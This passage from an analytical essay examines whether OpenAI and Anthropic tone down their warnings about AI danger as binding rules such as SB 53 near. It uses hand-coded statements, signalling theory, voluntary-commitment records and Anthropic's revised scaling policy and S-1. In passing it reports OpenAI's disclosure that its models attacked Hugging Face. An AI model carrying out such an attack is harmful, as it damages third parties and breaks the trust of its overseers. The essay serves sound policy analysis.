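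The word list also mixed terms about risk with terms about regulation, so a company that kept warning of disaster but stopped asking for laws would have a lower score. "Vulnerability" appeared 128 times in Anthropic's texts that year, but many of those mentions may have described what Mythos could do, since Anthropic was promoting the model for its ability to find security flaws. Ars Technica published the results in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so the count can't show whether OpenAI's language changed after the attack.

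In the table below, only the study by Carvão and colleagues and the Financial Times count give separate results for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Study | Texts or interviews | What it measures | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batzdorfer and Santagiustina | 348 EU submissions, 2020 to 2021 | Concern in writing against concern in a survey | No results by company |
| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 US comments | Sources cited | Grouped with other businesses |
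| Carvão and colleagues | 10,068 US comments, 2025 | Policy worldview | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* | Over 30,000 annual reports | Mentions of AI risk | Meta and Google's parent company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Saeri and colleagues | 539 documents from 200 companies | Whether a company acknowledges each risk | Listed companies only |
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews, 2024 | Experts' views of company influence | No current staff |
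| Financial Times count, in Ars Technica | Statements, posts and articles | Frequency of risk and regulation words | OpenAI and Anthropic |

### A study that could answer the question

To find out whether developers describe AI as less dangerous when a binding rule gets close, a researcher would need to choose the documents before reading them. The sample might be every position letter, piece of written testimony and consultation reply that the main developers have produced since 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of only one type of document, the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. It covers 2023 and 2024, so it leaves out Altman's second appearance, in 2025.

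The researcher would then record the stage each bill had reached on the day of each statement and which version of the text the company was discussing. The researcher would also need to record when a company said nothing. xAI, for example, took no public position on SB 53, and a study that collected only documents would drop the company from the sample at the point when it stopped making statements.

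Coders who expect companies to soften their warnings may read softening into an ambiguous sentence, so they should work from texts with dates, company names, bill numbers and AI model names removed. To check whether this worked, they could then guess the year of each text. If the texts were split equally among four years, random guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time, so a much higher score would mean that coders could still tell when the texts were written. The coding rules should also distinguish mentioning a risk from making a strong claim about it. For example, including biological weapons in a list is different from stating that a model could help make them within two years.

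Some changes affect the whole industry, such as a new president or a breakthrough in China. To allow for these, the researcher could compare companies that a bill would cover with companies that it would exempt:

effect = (C₂ − C₁) − (E₂ − E₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the covered companies' average scores, before and after the bill advances, for how serious they say the danger is. E₁ and E₂ are the same scores for exempt companies. If the covered companies' average fell from 3.0 to 2.2 while the exempt companies' average fell from 2.5 to 2.3, the estimated effect would be −0.8 minus −0.2, or −0.6.

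Comparing covered developers with exempt ones works only if both groups' statements would have changed by the same amount without the bill, and that is doubtful here. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the developers with the most revenue, while smaller developers have fewer policy staff and publish fewer letters. The bill may also change what exempt developers say. One that expects to outgrow the exemption may react as if it were already covered, and another may welcome a law that burdens its larger rivals.

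Comparing the two groups also does little to separate out the effects of events that affect a single company. The House draft came out on June 4, 2026. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that both companies also announced preliminary filings early that month to sell shares to the public. Amodei called for binding rules days later, and then the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) describes the ban as a threat to the long-term finances of the whole US industry. If Anthropic's tone had changed in July, the bill, the share sale and the export ban would all have been plausible causes.

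Sometimes a single event changes both the politics and the statements. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the government's new concern about AI safety to Mythos, a model good enough at hacking to worry officials. A powerful model can lead legislators to draft a bill and its developer to issue a warning at the same time, even if the warning isn't a response to the bill. Companies can also change their language for reasons that have little to do with new models or bills. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* discusses Altman's plea in 2026 to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after a week of violence. A coder would see a company softening its language about AI, but fear of violence would be enough to explain the change.

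A researcher can add controls for incidents and elections, but estimating their effects requires enough cases, and there are very few frontier developers. Suppose five developers are each equally likely to sound more or less worried after a bill advances, for reasons unrelated to the bill. All five would sound less worried about 3 percent of the time (1 in 32), and at least four would about 19 percent of the time. Four out of five developers softening their warnings would therefore be weak evidence that the bill had an effect.

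Even if all five developers softened their statements, that would be weaker evidence than if they had acted independently, because they react to one another. Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. If all five followed one leader, they would soften together by chance half the time, rather than 3 percent of the time. Studying more bills would help, but their timing overlaps. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act advanced in the same year, and the EU's rules began to apply between their votes.

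### Ten statements coded by hand

A small trial illustrates the difficulties. The table codes five statements from each company on the four things that can change. Four of each company's statements roughly match the other's in kind and period: testimony in 2023, letters on SB 1047 in August 2024, submissions to the White House in March 2025 and public proposals on November 30, 2026. The other two are Altman's 2025 testimony and Amodei's June 2026 essay. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records both men's testimony, including Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress that AI could enable the creation of biological weapons within two to three years. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) describes the June essay, in which Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here".

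A gravity score of 0 means no danger, 1 means a vague or limited danger, 2 means mass casualties or comparable damage, and 3 means a threat to humanity's survival or control. A remedy score of 0 means no new legal duty, 1 means transparency, 2 means required tests, audits or liability, and 3 means a power to stop a release. A dash means the account of the statement gives no position.

| Statement | Gravity | Main risk | Remedy | Level of government |
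|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023, testimony | 2 | Broad harm, including to jobs | 3 | Federal |
| OpenAI, August 2024, letter | 2 | Weapons; overregulation | 0 | Federal, not state |
| OpenAI, March 2025, submission | 2 | Losing to China; weapons | 0 | Federal, displacing some state rules |
| OpenAI, May 2025, testimony | 1 | Overregulation | 0 | Federal |
| OpenAI, November 2026, memo | 3 | Loss of control | 0 | None named |
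| Anthropic, July 2023, testimony | 2 | Biological weapons | — | — |
| Anthropic, August 2024, letter | 2 | Misuse | 2 | State, since Congress may not act |
| Anthropic, March 2025, submission | 2 | Biological weapons; losing to China | 2 | Federal |
| Anthropic, June 2026, essay | 2 | Cyberattacks | 3 | Federal |
| Anthropic, November 2026, essay | 3 | Loss of control; misuse | 3 | Federal, with states free to add more |

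The two companies have the same code for gravity in all four pairs, but different codes for remedy in all three pairs where both stated one. On this coding, they disagreed much more about what the law should require than about how bad the danger was. Both faced the same bills in Washington and Sacramento, so an approaching rule evidently doesn't push every developer in the same direction. The dates of the gravity codes also don't fit the idea that companies play down danger as rules get nearer. OpenAI's lowest code comes from May 2025, when no binding federal rule was close, and both companies' highest codes come from November 2026, when a Congress more interested in regulation was about to take over.

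These codes come from a single reading with the names and dates visible, which the design above is meant to prevent. The gravity scale is also coarse. Both companies score 2 for March 2025, although Anthropic reported worrying test results and OpenAI mostly listed dangers in passing. Carvão and colleagues concluded from the same two submissions that OpenAI downplayed safety, and a coder who agreed would give OpenAI a 1.

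Coders could disagree just as easily about Altman's 2023 testimony. His warning of significant harm to the world might score a 2, but he named no particular catastrophe, so a stricter coder would give it a 1. OpenAI's November memo is even harder to score. It has a 0 for remedy because its limits would rest on agreement between developers rather than a legal duty, but a coder who read its capability thresholds as a power to stop a release would give it a 3.

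The results depend as much on which statements are chosen as on how they are coded. The Future of Life Institute judged that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings", citing his talk of "lights out for all of us" in 2023 and a 2025 blog post in which he called the coming changes "manageable". If those two statements replaced his testimony, his gravity code would drop from 3 to 1, though an offhand warning and a considered essay are different kinds of statement. OpenAI's final remedy code would rise to at least 2 if its September request for mandatory national rules replaced the November memo.

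Suppose a second coder disagreed only about Altman's 2023 testimony, OpenAI's March 2025 submission and the remedy in its November memo. The two coders would still agree on 16 of the 19 numbers in the table, or 84 percent, about the same as the agreement on competitive risks in the study of annual reports. But under the second coder's scores, the companies would match on gravity in only two of the four pairs, and OpenAI would appear to have given up on binding rules after 2023 and later returned to them, rather than just given them up.

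## How much weight to give a company's statement

Hand-coding can show that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their gravest warnings in November 2026, but not whether either company believed what it wrote. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the general problem of how much a listener should believe information from someone who stands to gain from the listener's decision. The answer depends on how closely their interests match and on what the speaker gives up by making the statement.

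### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without penalty, whether it is true or false. Most warnings in interviews and essays are close to cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such talk can still inform a listener if the two sides want roughly similar things.

In their model, an expert knows a fact and a decision-maker acts on the expert's report. Suppose the fact is how dangerous AI is, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. A regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger requires. A company knows the true figure and wants a rule 10 points laxer. If the danger is 70, the regulator's ideal rule is 70 and the company's is 60.

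The company can't credibly report the exact figure. If the regulator believed every number, the company would say 60 when the truth was 70. Once the regulator started adding 10, the company would say 50, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the company says only that the danger is "high", meaning above 70, or "low", meaning anything up to 70. The regulator sets the rule at the middle of the stated range, which is 85 for "high" and 35 for "low". When the danger is 90, the company wants a rule of 80, so it prefers 85 to 35 and honestly says "high". When the danger is 50, it wants a rule of 40 and honestly says "low". The dividing line has to be 70, because at that level the company wants a rule of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85.

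If the gap between the company's and the regulator's ideal rules shrinks to 5 points, the company can credibly use three messages. If it grows to 25 points or more, no message is credible and the regulator should ignore the company. Messages therefore become vaguer as interests diverge. Altman's warning to the Senate in 2023 that things could go "quite wrong" was vague, but people also speak vaguely when they are unsure.

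In the example, "high" narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while "low" narrows it only to a range of 70. A company that wants lax rules therefore reveals more when it warns than when it reassures. But the regulator has to know whether the company has reason to understate or overstate the danger, and an AI developer may have reason to do both. Its warning can bring stricter rules, but it can also persuade investors that the product is powerful.

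### Acts that cost a sceptic more

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can convince people when words can't. Suppose a degree raises a graduate's lifetime pay by $100,000. The fees and effort of getting it amount to $60,000 for an able student, but $120,000 for a less able student, because the work is harder. Only the able student gains by enrolling, so employers can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

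A company's act is a costly signal of belief only if it costs more for a company that does not hold the belief. If a degree cost everyone $60,000 and everyone enrolled, employers would learn nothing from it about who to hire. An advertising campaign about AI safety costs about the same whether or not the company believes what it says. But supporting a law that lets officials hold back dangerous models costs more for a company that thinks the danger is imaginary, because it expects to lose months of sales for nothing. A company that thinks its next model may be dangerous would probably have delayed it anyway.

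A company's willingness to accept liability for disasters is weak evidence that it believes in the risk. A company that expects no disaster also expects never to pay for one, so accepting liability is cheaper for a sceptic than for a believer. Anthropic came close to acknowledging this in 2024, when it told California that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in. Fines for skipping a required test don't have this weakness, because a company can owe them even if no disaster happens.

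### A worked example

An observer can put rough numbers on this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a statement is if the company believes the risk is grave than if it doesn't:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the statement if it believes ÷ chance if it does not)

The percentages in this example are invented. An observer starts at even odds, or 50 percent, that a company believes the risk is grave. The company then issues a general warning. A company that believes the risk is grave would do so 80 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 60 percent of the time, since warnings also attract attention and investment. Dividing 0.80 by 0.60 gives 1.33, so the odds rise to 1.33 to 1, which is a probability of 1.33 ÷ 2.33, or 57 percent.

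| What the company does | If it believes | If it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a general warning | 80% | 60% | 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33 | 1.33 ÷ 2.33 = 57% |
| Backs a bill that binds it | 40% | 5% | 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8 | 8 ÷ 9 = 89% |
| Backs a bill that binds it but also burdens its rivals | 40% | 25% | 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6 | 1.6 ÷ 2.6 = 62% |
| Opposes a bill | 50% | 80% | 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625 | 0.625 ÷ 1.625 = 38% |

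Believers are equally likely to back either kind of bill. Support for a bill that burdens rivals is weaker evidence of belief because more non-believers also back it, as bootleggers backed Sunday closing laws. When Sacks complained that audits are a fixed cost that large developers can absorb, he was in effect arguing that support for audits belongs in the 62 percent row. Even if he is right, such support is still slight evidence of belief.

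Opposition lowers the probability only to 38 percent because a believer may also oppose a bill it thinks is badly designed. Silence would lower it further, to 33 percent, because on the same assumptions a believer says nothing 20 percent of the time and a non-believer 40 percent, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If nearly every company warns, an observer learns more from a company that doesn't warn than from one that does.

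When a company repeats a general warning, the repeats add very little evidence, because a company that gives its first warning for publicity will probably give the later ones for the same reason. Multiplying the ratios for five general warnings would raise the probability from 50 to 81 percent, which overstates the evidence.

The observer's starting estimate also matters. An observer who began at 20 percent would reach only 67 percent after the company backed a bill that bound it, while one who began at 80 percent would still be at 71 percent after the company opposed such a bill. Both would be reasoning correctly. The percentages for non-believers should be higher if a bill has little chance of passing, because a company that supports it is then unlikely to be bound by it.

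### Tests for a statement

All these calculations depend on how likely a company would be to say the same thing if it didn't believe it. An observer can look for evidence of that likelihood without inventing a percentage.

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face gave customers a reason to worry and led to a Senate investigation, so it is better evidence than a warning about unnamed future systems. The disclosure would be even stronger evidence if OpenAI could have kept the attack secret, but Hugging Face might have revealed it.

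A company is easier to hold to a statement that names a specific duty. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes this point about SB 1047. It describes the bill as "baseline documentation and review requirements" for a narrow class of models and complains that much of the industry fought even that. The description leaves out the bill's liability provisions, which gave some companies a serious reason to object. But the dispute showed which companies would accept particular duties once a legislator had written them down. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one is a specific duty, but OpenAI's capability limit mostly is not, because it has a unit but no figure.

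A company's statement also deserves more weight if it accepts a penalty for breaking the rule, especially a large one. For the developers with the heaviest duties under SB 53, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. Support for that fine deserves less weight than support for a power to stop a release, which could keep a developer's main product off the market for months.

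Private lobbying should match the public statement. Facebook reportedly lobbied against the Honest Ads Act while supporting it in public. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was a milder mismatch, because the company described a similar danger in private but asked for a weaker remedy. A trade group's position is weaker evidence, but a company can say when it disagrees with its group, so it is fair to ask why a company that claims to support a bill has stayed silent while its trade group fights it.

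Finally, a statement deserves more weight when it is consistent with what the company tells other audiences. OpenAI complained about European rules to the White House and the Senate, then offered California the EU's Code of Practice as a substitute for the state's own law. That makes its account of the harm from European rules hard to rely on. Differences in emphasis are less serious, because an engineer, an investor and a senator need to know different things, and a company can tell each of them the truth.

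### Danger and cost are separate claims

Companies often make claims about AI's dangers and a bill's costs in the same letter, and the two need to be weighed separately. In August 2024, OpenAI accepted that chemical, biological and nuclear risks needed attention, and predicted that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. The first claim was fairly credible because OpenAI opposed the bill and was conceding something to its supporters. The second deserves less weight because an opponent would have made it whether or not it was true, and other industries' forecasts of what a rule would cost have often been too high.

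If OpenAI exaggerated the loss of engineers, it did not necessarily exaggerate the risk from weapons. A company fighting a bill gains by making the danger look small and the bill's cost look large, so its denials of danger deserve roughly as much suspicion as its cost forecasts.

If a developer says that publishing a safety plan would require twenty new employees, but it already publishes a similar plan for the EU, only the extra work should count as a cost of the new rule. An inflated forecast can still point to a substantial cost. If a company forecasts a cost of $100 million a year and similar forecasts have typically been twice the real figure, the best guess is $50 million, which might still be too much for a rule with little benefit.

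A claim about danger is easier to check if the company releases its test results or lets outside evaluators examine the model. If it does neither, observers have little except the company's word and should discount the claim more heavily.

### The record on voluntary commitments

A company's new promises deserve some trust if it kept its past ones. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model.

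Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then checked the publications of 16 companies, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores.

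Wang and colleagues scored each of 16 companies on three indicators of model weight security. The average score was 17 percent, which means they found public evidence for about 8 of the 48 indicators across all companies. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories built few models of their own, and Apple had had less than six months to act. The scores also don't distinguish what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway. They do show that outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised.

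OpenAI scored highest on these voluntary commitments and opposed SB 1047 during the same period. These positions are compatible, since a company may be willing to do the work but object to penalties for not doing it. Good conduct under a voluntary scheme is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will support a binding rule.

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

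Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post that day. One was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Another reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. The post cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

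In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

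Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Roughly, a model counts as highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

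Suppose Anthropic builds such a model while two rivals are a few months behind, one careful and one careless. Anthropic has no secure lead, and the careless rival can't show that its risk is contained, so neither promise applies. This is also when Anthropic would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8.

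Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it changed the text openly. But a promise to pause is valuable only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before its models reached the levels where it expected the most difficulty. The earlier policy did have some effect. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it switched on in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

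This episode is much better evidence about Anthropic's promises than about its beliefs. The company kept its recommendations for the industry but stopped promising to follow them on its own, and it did not say that the danger had shrunk. A company might do that because it believed in the danger but expected its rivals to carry on, or because it had never intended to pause. A company that believed in the danger would be more likely to ask for a law that bound everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training a model until January, which no law required, is also stronger evidence than another promise would be.

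### A warning written for investors

In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue over an S-1 that misstates or leaves out an important fact, so this statement deserves somewhat more weight than one that carries no legal risk.

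The threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from omitting risks more than from exaggerating them, because a company may have to pay its shareholders if it suffers from a danger it left out, but loses little by listing a remote one. The risk section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). That is more than four times the length of Meta's, and well above the 50,400 words from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. The length shows that Anthropic's lawyers were thorough, but not how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

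Before the filing came out, The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, pointed out another constraint on what Anthropic could say in it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had already spoken publicly about a risk far worse than losing money. If the filing played this risk down, one of Anthropic's own senior researchers would be on record contradicting it. Leaving the risk out would have been awkward even if the company wanted to sound reassuring.

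The wording of a company's statement is more informative than its length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. In September, Amodei had written at length about losing control of AI, and the filing, written for a different audience, contains a much weaker version of that warning.

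According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Amodei had given the same process as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic thinks the process is dangerous but that stopping alone would achieve nothing, which is also how it justified dropping the promise to pause. Investors and safety advocates could still form very different ideas of what the company intends.

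### Does talk of catastrophe serve the companies?

Some critics think AI companies warn of catastrophe to steer regulation towards their own interests and away from the public's. These critics disagree about what the companies would gain.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that alarm about a new technology leads legislators to write special laws for it in a hurry. A few large companies have a great deal at stake in the text, while the harm from a bad law is spread thinly over everyone else, so the companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and the result protects them from newcomers. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as the rules on negligence and fraud. A company's warnings would protect it in this way only if they helped bring about a law that burdened its rivals more than itself. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are poor examples of such a law because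 they put most of their duties on the largest developers.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, have nearly the opposite worry, that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Companies present their own safety tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous.
2. They also tell legislators that the science of testing is too young for detailed laws.
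3. Officials respond by supporting more research and relying on voluntary standards.
4. Binding rules therefore come later or demand less.

Yew and Judge have good evidence for the first two steps. OpenAI described its tests as "science-backed", but in 2023 it also called risk evaluation "nascent". Amodei told California in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". A company can honestly hold both positions, since a test may be good enough to justify caution but too crude to justify a fine. Anthropic's later trouble with its biology tests suggests that the science really was immature and that the company had relied too heavily on thresholds it could not measure.

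The third step also has some support. Yew and Judge note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft help pay for a fund that supports outside safety research, and that Britain's AI safety institute often doesn't publish its test results. The last step is the weakest. GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, so the frameworks did not prevent binding law. They may have made it milder, but nobody knows what legislators would have written without them. Yew and Judge also write more about safety techniques than about warnings of extinction, and they don't argue that the techniques fail.

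Dickinson's theory predicts special laws that keep rivals out, while Yew and Judge's theory predicts voluntary schemes. A critic who takes both outcomes as proof that the warnings were a trick has a theory that no evidence could contradict. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak or missing rules, and also about rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

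That worry is close to the charge that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports critics' complaint that such talk diverts money and attention, and notes that some researchers dispute this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into four supposed effects and the premise that these distract from present harm. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the paper's replies to the argument also come from an interested party.

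| Supposed effect of talk about extinction | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | Investment did soar, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Executives are prominent in most industries, and many people outside the companies share the concern |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | They also respond to present problems, as Google did when it withdrew a faulty image generator |
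| Politicians legislate for the future and neglect the present | Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047 |

The reply about investment is persuasive, but the one about politicians is less so, because the main frontier bills of 2025 and 2026 dealt with catastrophes and left surveillance and discrimination mostly to other laws. Many of those other laws did exist, though, and in 2025 the Senate voted to protect state rules on matters such as deepfakes and robocalls. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that the amount of attention isn't fixed, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. A legislative committee has limited time, so a bill on catastrophe can delay a bill on bias even if the public worries about both.

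Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since public fear usually leads to calls for more. Tobacco and energy companies mostly played down the harm instead. This is a good reply to the charge that companies warn of risk to avoid all rules, but a weaker one to the charge that they want to choose the rules, because a company may welcome a regulator it expects to influence.

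News coverage offers a little evidence about which arguments companies use. Birhane and colleagues read 100 articles and recorded 249 instances of methods that can lead to capture. The most common justifications were claims that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of articles) and complaints about red tape (15 percent). Appeals to the national interest were also among the most frequent. If warnings of catastrophe were the industry's main tool against regulation, they should have ranked near the top. But the researchers did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and the two people coding each article chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences.

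Scientists with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely, and he and Yoshua Bengio later supported SB 1047. Other scientists disagree with them. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Birhane and colleagues point out that the industry pays for a good deal of academic research on AI, so not every professor is an outsider. Warnings from independent scientists are a reason to take the danger seriously, but scientists have not settled how large it is.

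A claim can be true even if the company making it has a motive to exaggerate. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the ozone hole was real. In the worked example, suppose a stronger commercial motive raised a non-believer's chance of issuing a warning from 60 to 80 percent. Believers and non-believers would then be equally likely to warn, so the ratio would be 1 and the observer would stay at 50 percent. Someone who thinks the warnings are pure marketing should therefore ignore them rather than treat them as evidence that AI is safe, and should judge the danger from test results, incidents and the work of independent scientists.
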